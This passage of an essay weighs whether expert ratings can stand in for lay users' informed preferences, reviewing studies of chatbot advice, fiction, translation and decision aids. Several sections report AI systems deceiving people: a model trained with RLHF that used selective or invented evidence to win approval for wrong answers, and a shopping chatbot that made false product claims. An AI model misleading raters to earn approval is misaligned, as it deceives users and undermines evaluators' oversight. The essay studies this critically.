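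*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from lay adults and therapists. It took 90 questions from a website where licensed therapists answer the public, and paired one therapist's answer to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Each of 150 adults from an online survey pool and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers to three questions. Both groups judged whether each answer was clear, addressed the question, and was supportive and respectful, and whether they liked it overall. The therapists also judged whether it was professionally acceptable.

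The lay group rated the chatbots higher on all five qualities, by margins far too large to be due to chance. The therapists also rated all three chatbots higher on all six of theirs, but only three of those 18 differences met the strict threshold that Wang and colleagues set to account for the number of tests. That is unsurprising with 23 therapists, and the consistent direction of the differences is still some evidence that therapists favoured the chatbots. A bigger limitation is that the researchers checked every answer beforehand to make sure that none was harmful. This sensible precaution removed the answers on which therapists and lay people would be most likely to disagree.

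Both groups were less favourable to chatbots when asked about the source of the advice rather than the answers themselves. About three quarters of the lay participants would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist, and only 9% leaned towards a chatbot. About a quarter of the therapists would recommend chatbots to patients for general information, but 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend them for the kind of advice given in therapy. Raters comparing two outputs are asked only which text they prefer, which is different from whom they would prefer to rely on.

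*User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026) compared a physiotherapist's answer to a single question from an online health forum with ChatGPT-4's answer. The 224 people in Germany who rated both gave ChatGPT's answer a median empathy score of 4.4 and the physiotherapist's 2.6. Three other physiotherapists also preferred ChatGPT's answer, giving it median scores of 3 for accuracy and 5 for completeness, against 2 on both for the physiotherapist's answer.

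The physiotherapy comparison is weak evidence that lay people judge as professionals do. The chatbot's answer had about 290 words, with numbered sections and specific exercises, while the physiotherapist's had about 55 words of general advice. Everyone also read the physiotherapist's answer first, and 37% of the lay sample had a health-related degree. In Kumar, Zhang and colleagues' *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), teachers, fitness coaches and other professionals also ranked chatbot advice above the most popular Reddit replies, but the Reddit users who had voted for those replies never saw the chatbot's.

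Agreement about such unequal pairs is weak evidence that experts and users share priorities. A judge will prefer an answer that is both more accurate and more readable, however they weigh the two qualities. Differences in priorities affect the choice only when each answer is better in one respect, as with answers C and D in the earlier table. Most pairs in these studies compare a long, polished answer with a brief one that a busy professional wrote for free. A developer choosing between two versions of its own model rarely has such an easy comparison.

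*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares expert and lay ratings of chatbots' emotional support replies on three qualities, labelled Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The two experts agreed well on Soothe (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), less well on Reframe (0.69) and much less on Endorse (0.40). Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another, with intraclass correlations (another measure of agreement, with a maximum of 1) of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 for the same qualities. But the average lay score agreed moderately with the average expert score, with kappas of 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41.

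Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each lay rater, so the averages can agree even when individuals do not. An expert could therefore match the average lay opinion fairly well but predict any one user's opinion poorly. These scores also describe a reply's qualities, which users may value differently. Two people can agree that a reply is soothing even if only one of them wants a soothing reply.

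### Legal and financial advice

Studies of law and finance have used professionals differently. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, wrote 18 short cases in British traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions from a Reddit forum. Three lawyers and ChatGPT-4o each gave advice on all the cases in their field, and lay people rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it. Among the 50 participants who did not know who had written the advice, ChatGPT's advice scored 7.23 and the lawyers' scored 6.74. A second experiment with 78 new participants gave a similar result, with 7.08 for ChatGPT and 6.82 for the lawyers.

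Nobody with legal training rated the advice, so the study can't show whether lay people preferred worse advice. One of the cases suggests how they might. Somebody building a fence said that the council had rejected their plans and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT cited planning legislation and recommended complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A reader who doesn't know this could easily feel more confident acting on ChatGPT's answer and give up the right to build the fence they planned. A lawyer rating the two answers would probably notice the problem, and the reader might too once somebody had pointed it out.

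Another 50 participants saw a label naming the author of each piece of advice. They rated ChatGPT's advice at 7.42 and the lawyers' at 7.30, a difference small enough to be chance. Knowing the author may have weakened the preference for ChatGPT, but the evidence that the label had any effect is weak. The label also doesn't show whether a particular piece of advice is good. A reader who raises her score because a lawyer wrote the advice is trusting the profession without knowing the relevant law.

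For *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote advice for eight personal finance situations in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum. For each situation, the facts, numbers, recommendation and main reasoning were the same in all three styles. The 285 American adults who read the advice rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten qualities, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations, which is a small to moderate difference.

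"Expert" in this experiment refers to a style of writing, and all the raters were lay people, so the result does not show that financial planners and their clients agree. It also does not contradict the preference for ChatGPT's legal advice, because Kapadia and colleagues designed the AI style themselves and caution that it does not represent AI assistants in general.

The experiment does show how lay people judge qualities they can't check. Participants thought the AI-style advice was more likely to mislead someone with little financial knowledge and to cause financial harm, even though its substance was identical. They may have been partly right, since wording that is harder to understand can mislead people, but the result suggests that style affects how accurate an answer seems.

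This makes the information gap larger than in the first section's model, where users gave every answer a 7 for perceived accuracy. Suppose B's pleasant style makes it seem one point more accurate than A. With an accuracy weight of 0.6, the user now prefers B by 2.6 points instead of 2.0, and the information gap grows from 2.4 points to 3.0. She would still prefer A if she knew the truth, but an observer who saw only the ratings would think she preferred B more strongly than before.

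Labels could also mislead people. When Kapadia and colleagues put an expert label on the AI-style advice, its scores for overall quality and fit to the situation were each 0.47 standard deviations higher than without a label. Information about an answer therefore brings people closer to an informed preference only if it is true and relevant.

### What each group asks of an answer

The researchers chose the scales in these studies. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to write their own criteria for judging answers. Five dietitians and five maths teachers wrote criteria for three tasks in their field, such as advising somebody with Crohn's disease or giving a pupil a hint. Ten lay users, who had seen a dietitian or had help from a tutor, did the same, and so did five language models. Everyone wrote their criteria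 after reading the task and revised them after seeing three answers.

The dietitians' first criteria included facts a lay person would be unlikely to know, such as a limit on added sugar as a share of the recommended daily amount. The lay users asked for ingredient lists, affordable food and plain language. Before seeing any answers, the lay users in the nutrition group wrote an average of 1.8 criteria about visual format, and the dietitians wrote none. The dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria requiring the model to ask follow-up questions, and the lay users wrote none. The models' criteria mostly restated the task.

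The second round suggests that these differences do not simply reflect different priorities. After seeing the answers, the dietitians added an average of 1.4 criteria about format and 4.2 about whether the answer was understandable, compared with 1.8 about understandability from the lay users. One dietitian asked that the answer not mention the glycaemic index (a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar), while a criterion from one of the models called for explaining it. The dietitians evidently cared about readability, but had not thought of it until they saw text that a client might struggle with.

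The groups' criteria also grew more alike in the second round. Szymanski and colleagues warn that this may be because everyone was reacting to the same answers, and people tend to ask for whatever a good example already contains. Each group had five people, so the averages are rough. But the result matters for developers who use rubrics, because an expert who writes criteria before seeing answers may leave out qualities the same expert would reward in a direct comparison.

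The dietitians' request for follow-up questions also shows that they knew the task included little information about the user. They thought the right advice depended on the person's eating history, state of mind and preferences.

### Why these ratings leave the proxy claim open

Researchers often put different questions to the two groups, and sometimes no professionals rated anything.

| Study | What professionals did | What lay people rated |
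|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 6 clinicians rated information quality and empathy | 30 volunteers rated satisfaction |
| Armbruster and colleagues | 15 physicians rated empathy, usefulness, correctness and harm | 64 patients rated empathy and usefulness |
| Afolabi and colleagues | 5 physicians rated accuracy, completeness, harm and other clinical qualities | 10 people rated actionability, ease and trust |
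| Wang and colleagues | 23 therapists rated the five lay qualities and professional acceptability | 150 people rated five qualities |
| Schulz and colleagues | 3 physiotherapists rated accuracy, terminology and completeness | 224 people rated empathy, comprehensibility and discriminatory content |
| Schneiders and colleagues | 3 lawyers wrote advice | 178 people rated confidence in acting on it, and 110 guessed its author |
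| Kapadia and colleagues | None took part as raters | 285 people rated ten qualities |

Physicians who rate accuracy and lay people who rate ease of understanding can give different scores without disagreeing. A physician might find the same answer hard to read, and a lay person might accept that it is accurate. In the two studies in the table where both groups answered some of the same questions, they preferred the same source overall. The clearest disagreement on a shared question is over the usefulness of the 16 answers that physicians flagged in the German study. Supporters of the proxy claim can argue that patients would have lowered their scores if a physician had explained the danger. Critics can argue that many patients would still have found an answer useful after hearing that one specialist in three was worried about it, and the data fit both predictions.

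The lay raters were also not the people who had asked the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this was true of their volunteers, whom they call the closest available proxy for patients. A volunteer reading a stranger's message about chest pain is in some ways closer to the clinician's position than to the patient's because, like the clinician, the volunteer is not frightened and does not have to decide what to do that evening. Lay raters may therefore agree with experts more than real users would, or may forgive a cold reply that would have upset the person who received it.

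None of the 15 people who rated the r/AskDocs answers had to choose between them. Their scores can still give a rough idea of what an informed user would choose, if the physicians' accuracy scores stand for true accuracy and the lay scores for readability. ChatGPT's answers were 0.54 points more accurate than Gemini's and 0.37 points harder to understand. For a user with an accuracy weight of w, ChatGPT's lead is

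0.54w − 0.37(1 − w) = 0.91w − 0.37

This is positive when w is above about 0.41. The user in the first section, with a weight of 0.6, would choose ChatGPT, as the physicians' scores suggest. A user with a weight of 0.3 would choose Gemini even after learning how accurate each answer was. The calculation treats a point on the physicians' scale as equal to a point on the lay scale, which may be wrong. It also needs a weight, which the researchers did not ask the lay raters for.

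## Comparisons of expert and lay ratings of prose and translation

A patient reading advice about gallstones may not know the one medical fact that makes the advice dangerous. A reader comparing two passages of fiction can tell which one holds her attention, and if a professional writer prefers the other, it is not obvious what the writer could tell her that would change her mind. Translation falls between these cases. Someone who reads only English can judge whether the English version of a Polish novel is pleasant to read, but not whether it matches the Polish.

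### Imitations of fifty authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The writers came from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest practical degree in creative writing. For each author, the writers and models received the same 20 sample excerpts, description of the author's style, and outline of a passage to write in up to 450 words.

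The writers then judged pairs of one human and one machine excerpt, never including their own work. A group of 516 college-educated general readers with no specialised training in writing also judged such pairs. Nobody knew which excerpt came from a machine. For writing quality, raters chose the better written excerpt. For faithfulness to the author's style, they also saw the original passage. The two questions together produced 10,920 judgments.

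The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Readers compared excerpts from these models with the same writers' imitations.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers pick the machine's excerpt 70 times in 100, the odds of their choosing it are 70/30, or 2.33, and the odds of their choosing the human one are 30/70, or 0.43. Dividing 2.33 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of about 5.4. A ratio of 1 means no preference, a higher one favours the machine, and a lower one favours the human. If p is the share of choices that go to the machine, then

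OR = (p / (1 − p))²

Because each ratio is the square of the odds, the ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the MFA readers' ratios for prompted text as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing. But the ratio for quality, 0.13, means that these readers chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time, a little under three times as often as the machine's. The table uses the formula above to convert each quality ratio into a share of choices. For the fine-tuned text, these shares match the probabilities that the researchers report.

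| Machine text | Readers | Odds ratio for quality | Share choosing the machine's excerpt | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | MFA | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | MFA | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

When the models worked from a prompt, the MFA readers favoured the human prose and the general readers mildly favoured the machine's, so a developer who relied on the MFA readers would have steered a model away from prose that general readers preferred. After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the machine's prose. The MFA readers' change of side on quality is less certain than the general readers' preference, since its margin of error runs from about 52% to 63%. It also rests on only 30 machine excerpts, and readers compared each with three human ones.

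The human excerpts were imitations that the writers produced for $75 each, so the results are weak evidence of how the machines compare with the writers' own best work. The MFA readers also had a professional stake in the outcome, although the blind format limited its influence.

### Whether scattered readers share a preference

When judging the quality of prompted text, pairs of MFA readers chose the same excerpt about 77% of the time, compared with 61% expected by chance (kappa = 0.41). Pairs of general readers agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance.

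The general readers' kappa of 0.08 also gives a rough estimate of how they would split over a single pair, with the share choosing the machine's excerpt usually between 43% and 71%. If the shares follow a bell curve, an expert who always predicted the majority's choice would match only about 63% of individual readers' choices, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Expert raters cannot stand in for this group very well because the readers disagree too much with one another for any single choice to represent them.

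Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement because general readers' tastes vary. If each reader has a firm preference, an expert can represent only those who share hers. But many readers may have had no firm preference and would have chosen differently the next day, like some of the raters Ghafouri and colleagues studied. In that case, the expert's choice doesn't contradict any settled preference, and readers might form an informed one only by reading more slowly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the same people to judge the same pairs twice.

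Although general readers' choices were scattered, their lean towards prompted AI text was too large to be chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's passages. A developer with millions of users may reasonably care about a lean of four or seven points, even though it barely helps predict what any one user would like.

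Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the same experiment with a smaller lay group of 131 judges, and concluded from the experts' higher agreement that developers and researchers need experts for tasks like this. That conclusion needs further argument, because the experts could also have agreed if MFA programmes had taught them the same taste, which might be no closer to what general readers would want on reflection.

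### Clichés, slang and long sentences

Both groups had to explain their choices, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the explanations. Lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they called a passage moving or powerful without saying what made it so. The MFA readers wrote more, averaging 126 words to the lay judges' 79, and discussed the narrator's voice, particular images, and places where the prose explained too much.

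*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled readers' preferences in five datasets of human and AI stories and found two main types of reader, closely related to expertise. The mostly lay type valued readability, but also varied vocabulary and complex sentences.

Some of the lay judges' complaints were about features they had clearly noticed. One asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Knowing that Wallace is famous for very long sentences would help the judge decide which excerpt sounded more like him, but it would not make the sentences less tiring. In another pair, an MFA reader praised an excerpt for its odd narrative voice and internet slang, while a lay judge found the same excerpt too conversational and had to reread it.

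Clichés are a harder case. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. When MFA readers judged style, their odds of choosing an excerpt were 6.3 times lower at the top of the detection scale than at the bottom, and the result for quality was similar. General readers did not penalise detectable text.

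To find out what the MFA readers were reacting to, the researchers had a language model list possible clichés in each excerpt. Two of the researchers checked the lists separately and kept only the phrases that both considered clichés. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detectability and the MFA readers' choices in the prompted text. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Clichés and two other features of style together accounted for only about a quarter of the link, so most of the MFA readers' dislike of prompted text has some other source.

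The experiment did not test whether general readers would mind the clichés if somebody pointed them out, and there are arguments both ways. A phrase is a cliché because of how often it appears elsewhere, which a reader can't see on the page. But Hume's true judges could point out what others had missed and persuade them, and a writer might do the same with a stale phrase. A single excerpt also hides repetition across stories. Someone who reads a chatbot's stories every week will keep meeting the same phrases, and she might choose differently if she knew this in advance.

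However, plenty of people enjoy familiar phrases, and learning that a phrase is common need not spoil it. Readers of romance novels may even look for such phrases. A fair test would have general readers choose between two models after reading 20 excerpts from each, which would show them the repetition without teaching them to dislike it.

The MFA readers did not always think their choices through. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after revealing which excerpts a machine had written. One said they were "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. An expert's rating may thus be an immediate preference that the expert would revise on reflection, and such a rating is a doubtful proxy for a lay user's informed preference.

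### Translation errors that readers cannot see

In translation, professionals can check a text against something outside it. *Experts, Errors, and Context*, by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) at Google, used news articles from a 2020 machine-translation competition, translated from English into German and from Chinese into English. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the translations from 0 to 6 with the source sentence alongside. Each set included human translations and the best machine ones. These are some of the average scores for English to German:

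| Translation | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Highest-scoring machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Lowest-scoring machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The professionals ranked all three human translations above every machine translation. The crowd workers hardly distinguished between the translations, and ranked the best machine translation above the paraphrase, in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. In Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and the two human translations second and seventh, whereas the professionals ranked both human translations above the machines. The professionals' averages used three ratings per sentence and the crowd workers' only one, so noise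 may explain some of the crowd workers' difficulty in telling the translations apart.

Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easy to rate. If so, the preference would come from the rating task rather than from lay readers' taste. Somebody reading the news in German doesn't compare each sentence with the English. The crowd workers' scores may therefore represent ordinary readers no better than the professionals' scores do.

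Another group of professionals marked every error they found and classed it as major or minor. In English to German, machine translations received 4.3 times as many penalty points for mistranslation as human translations did. About 24% of accuracy errors were major, compared with 2% of fluency errors. In Chinese to English, the figures were 69% and 11%. Most of the major errors would therefore be hard to notice for someone reading only the translation, because a sentence can be fluent and still have the wrong meaning.

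Lay raters can miss translation errors that professionals notice. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) reports that in an earlier project covering 11 languages, crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little when asked to edit them. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that when sentences appear in random order, neither lay nor expert raters can notice mistakes that depend on the surrounding text, such as a name that changes halfway through.

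The professionals' scores reflect value judgments as well as facts. Freitag and colleagues gave a major error five points and a minor error one. They chose five because it ranked the systems consistently while still separating them, and did not base it on readers' reports of how much each error bothered them. In Chinese-to-English translation, human translators left out or added material more often than the machines did. The researchers suggest that the translators were willing to give up some accuracy for fluency. A translator writing for readers may therefore make a choice that another translator, hired to mark errors, will penalise.

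Machine translation has improved greatly since then, and more recent work has asked readers to judge it. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, recruited 15 people who read at least a dozen books a year. Each read long extracts from two recent novels, translated from French, Polish or Japanese, in both the published translation and a version that current AI systems had produced and revised. Two readers judged each of the 15 novels, and they preferred the published translation in 19 of 30 comparisons. At least a day later, they compared the same extracts side by side in passages of about 300 words, and chose the published translation in 522 of 772 comparisons.

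Only the side-by-side result is statistically significant, and Ferstler and colleagues describe the preference as clearer there. But the shares are close, at 63% and 68%, and much of the difference in significance comes from the larger number of choices. The result is therefore weak evidence that close reading changes what people like.

The readers compared only English texts, so they had no way to notice a mistranslation. They preferred the published professional translations, finding them easier to read, clearer, smoother and more absorbing. They often liked the AI versions too, and chose them in about a third of the short passages. Every automatic measure the researchers tried, including language models used as judges, rated the AI translations higher, so replacing the readers with an AI judge would have reversed the result.

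### Wine and trained taste

Wine tasters, unlike raters of translations, have no source text against which to judge accuracy. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings, in which 506 people rated wines costing from $1.65 to $150 on a scale from 1 (bad) to 4 (great). Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew the prices. About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

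The researchers fitted a separate line for each group, using the natural logarithm of the price:

- untrained tasters: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)
- trained tasters: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

If one wine costs ten times as much as another, untrained tasters should score it about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale and trained tasters about 7 points higher. The two groups' predicted scores are equal at $25.70, and below that price trained tasters should give the lower scores. The increase for trained tasters is uncertain because it is significant only at the 10% level. The model explains only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings, so price is a poor guide to whether either kind of taster will enjoy a particular bottle. Price is also only an indirect sign of expert opinion, although critics' scores do affect it.

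Goldstein and colleagues describe experiments by Weil that come closer to separating what people notice from what they like. Tasters received three glasses, two of them holding the same wine, and had to find the odd one out. When the wines came from a good and a bad year, 41% succeeded, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Those who could tell the wines apart noticed the difference that critics care about but did not share the critics' preference, as they were about as likely to prefer the bad year as the good one.

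Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether training gives people a taste for expensive wine or whether people who already have that taste sign up for training. The answer affects whether a trained taster can be treated as an informed version of an untrained one. If the taste comes first, a course would not change most drinkers' preferences, and trained tasters are people whose tastes were different to begin with. If training creates the taste, most drinkers might come to share it, but through practice that changed how they respond to wine, not by learning a fact about the bottle.

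Learning a fact can also change the experience itself. In an experiment that Goldstein and colleagues report, researchers added vinegar to ordinary beer. People who learned of the vinegar before tasting rated the beer lower than people who learned of it between tasting and rating. Both groups had the same true information when they chose a score, so it is hard to say whose rating is the informed one.

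### Where an expert can stand in for a reader

A mistranslated clause in a contract is a hidden error. The reader wants the translation to mean the same as the original but can't see that it doesn't. A translator can show her the error by explaining the sentence, and her tastes don't have to change. In the earlier model, this is an information gap.

A trained taste is a preference that comes from practice rather than from knowing something about the object. The lay judge who disliked the slang and the MFA reader who praised it had both noticed it. Explaining what the slang was for might change the lay judge's mind. If she understood the explanation and still preferred the plainer passage, the remaining disagreement would be a difference in priorities, and the MFA reader would be a poor proxy for her.

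The proxy claim therefore makes good sense for translations of contracts, safety instructions or news, where the meaning matters most and professionals can find errors that readers would want to avoid. It makes much less sense for fiction read for pleasure, where lay readers can state their own preferences and cost less to hire. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid MFA readers $75 to compare ten pairs for quality and paid general readers about $15 an hour.

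Many users who request prose have an aim that an experienced reader can help with. A job applicant may like a letter full of phrases that a recruiter has read 200 times that week, and she would probably want to know. A recruiter would judge that letter better than a novelist would. Wedding guests are a general audience, so an MFA reader's dislike of a familiar line is little reason to cut it from the speech. A student on a writing course is paying partly to have her taste changed, so a trained reader has a better claim to speak for the preferences she hopes to have.

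Readers may also care who wrote a text. In the translation study, readers correctly identified the machine's version in only 17 of 30 cases, but they tended to prefer the version they believed to be human. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept all their comparisons blind and say they cannot tell whether the preferences they found would hold if authorship were disclosed. A reader who wants a novel to be written by a person cannot learn who wrote it by rereading the text, and neither can an expert who judges it blind.

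## Experiments that inform lay people and record what they then choose

Some experimenters have told people the facts and let them choose again, as the first section suggested. These experiments come closest to testing the proxy claim directly, because expert ratings have to predict these informed choices for the claim to hold.

The second choice is better informed than the first, but it is still an imperfect match for a fully informed preference because nobody can tell a person every relevant fact. Learning may also change what she cares about, as Rosati argued. Somebody also has to pick the facts, and a physician who decides which risks a patient hears about can bring her own priorities into the patient's choice without recommending anything.

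### Patients who learn about their options first

Medicine has the most experience with such experiments. A patient decision aid, such as a booklet or video, sets out the options for a treatment or test, gives the evidence on their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out how much each outcome matters to them. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, published its latest review of these aids, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, in 2024. The review covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, who faced 71 decisions, such as those about heart treatment, cancer screening and joint replacement. The trials compared using an aid with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing extra.

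Patients who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 1.75 times as likely to choose an option that fitted their own informed values. This last measure is close to the definition of an informed preference, but it comes from only 21 of the trials, and the reviewers rate the evidence as moderately certain.

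The evidence is less clear on whether patients then chose different treatments. In the review's previous edition, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) reported a relative risk of 0.86 for choosing major elective surgery, a borderline result. If 50 in 100 patients would choose surgery under usual care, about 43 would after using an aid. For choosing prostate cancer screening with a blood test (PSA), the relative risk was 0.88.

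Other reviews have found smaller effects or none. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* pooled 58 trials with 14,981 adults and found a relative risk of 0.97 for choosing the invasive treatment, with a margin of error from 0.90 to 1.04. The effect varied with the type of surgery. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* reviewed 19 trials with 12,781 men and concluded that the aids may make no difference to whether men are screened. Informed patients may choose surgery and screening a little less often, but the evidence for a general shift is weak.

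Patients learned a lot but the totals hardly moved, perhaps because usual care had already given many of them the advice that mattered. Another possible explanation is that patients changed their minds in both directions. One large European trial suggested that PSA screening reduces deaths from prostate cancer but not deaths overall. On learning this, a man who particularly fears prostate cancer might decide to have the test, and a man who mainly wants to avoid unnecessary treatment might decide against it. If equal numbers switched each way, the screening rate would stay the same while more men made a choice that suited them. The rise in choices that fitted patients' values is consistent with this, although it does not show how many people switched.

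If this explanation is right, no single recommendation from a panel of urologists could suit both men, just as no single model could suit users with different priorities.

These reviews cannot show how often informed patients chose what their own clinicians recommended, because the trials compared them with other patients. The closest evidence is that patients who used an aid were less likely to leave the decision to the clinician (relative risk 0.72), so some of the choices under usual care were the clinicians'. Overall surgery rates were nearly equal, so clinicians probably weren't pushing patients as a group far from what informed patients choose. But clinicians' recommendations could still have differed from many individual patients' informed choices. Researchers could count these cases in a trial by asking each clinician for a recommendation before the patient uses the aid.

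Patients who used an aid regretted their decisions no less than other patients did. The information may still have helped them, because a lack of regret is weak evidence that a patient chose well. A patient who has had an operation seldom finds out how she would have done without it.

### Answers that raters cannot check in time

Chatbot users often lack the facts too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations between users and language models. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those responses had at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert in Italian comics, kept questioning the model until it made something up. Most of the other conversations were about topics such as recipes, feelings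 or politics, where correcting factual errors would change fewer choices.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a lack of time can matter. In its experiment, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Each question had two possible answers, and the model argued for one of them. The evaluators earned more for judging correctly. They judged answers from the same model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had written them.

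The training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but the evaluators approved its answers more often. With a reward model built for this task, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. They accepted 65.1% of the model's wrong answers, up from 41.0%. After training, the model gave selective or invented evidence for its wrong answers. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern among students of computing and electronics who had ten minutes to check a program. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

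The evaluators had the same passage as the people who had established the correct answers, but those people had no time limit. So access to the facts is not enough to produce an informed preference. A lay rater with a link to a clinical guideline and three minutes to read it is hardly better informed than one without the link. The programming result suggests that expert raters may also need more time, since those evaluators had relevant training.

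Giving raters more time may not solve the problem either. The reward model for the reading task imitated people who had judged answers without time constraints, and the model trained against it still became better at misleading the evaluators. The models in this experiment are old and small, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Models could still learn to mislead raters wherever raters cannot check an answer.

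### Telling raters what happened next

A researcher can show raters the consequences of an answer instead of giving them more time to check it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some chatbots on ratings made immediately after a conversation and others on ratings made after a simulated outcome. A language model simulated the raters in training. The language model that simulated the outcome did not rely on the chatbot's replies, so the chatbot could not earn a higher rating by making the future sound better than it was.

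Liang and colleagues then tested two of the chatbots on 200 people in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn the products' features only by asking the chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

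| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

True utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so somebody who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,000 scored 0.8.

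Before participants learned the outcome, their ratings of the two chatbots differed by only 0.05 points, which could easily be chance with about 100 people per chatbot. Afterwards the second chatbot led by 1.06 points. The initial ratings gave a developer no reason to choose the second chatbot, although participants would clearly have wanted it once they knew the outcome. The first chatbot's fall from 3.74 to 2.65 reflects an information gap of the kind that experts can close, according to the proxy claim. Anyone who could see the specifications would have marked down a false claim about 8K resolution at once.

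The shop would have been easy for experts to judge, because Liang and colleagues told participants what to want. A real shopper might be more willing than a television specialist to accept a lower resolution for a lower price. No experts rated the chatbots, so the study doesn't show whether they would have agreed with the participants' second ratings.

Learning an outcome can also mislead people. In the shop, the outcome depended directly on whether the chatbot had told the truth. But a parent might follow a chatbot's correct advice to wait until morning and then see her child get worse overnight, as a few children will. If she then gives the advice a low rating, she is blaming it for bad luck. It would be fairer to tell her what usually happens to 100 children with the same symptoms, as decision aids do when they describe risks.

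### Informing people and steering them

By choosing which facts to give people, a researcher can move their preferences in whichever direction the researcher wants. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied what raters believe about the system they are training. In their example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who believes that the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road. If the car actually drives badly, training on that preference may send it off the cliff. So a rater's informed preference between two behaviours can depend on facts about the system as well as on what the videos show.

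To test whether such beliefs affect people's choices, Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. After removing inattentive participants and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed 46 people in each group.

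Participants who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash is the more cautious exceeds the chance of the reverse by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis kept only answers given with extremely high confidence. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that two opposite videos can lead people to different preferences, but it doesn't show how much either video changed their initial preferences.

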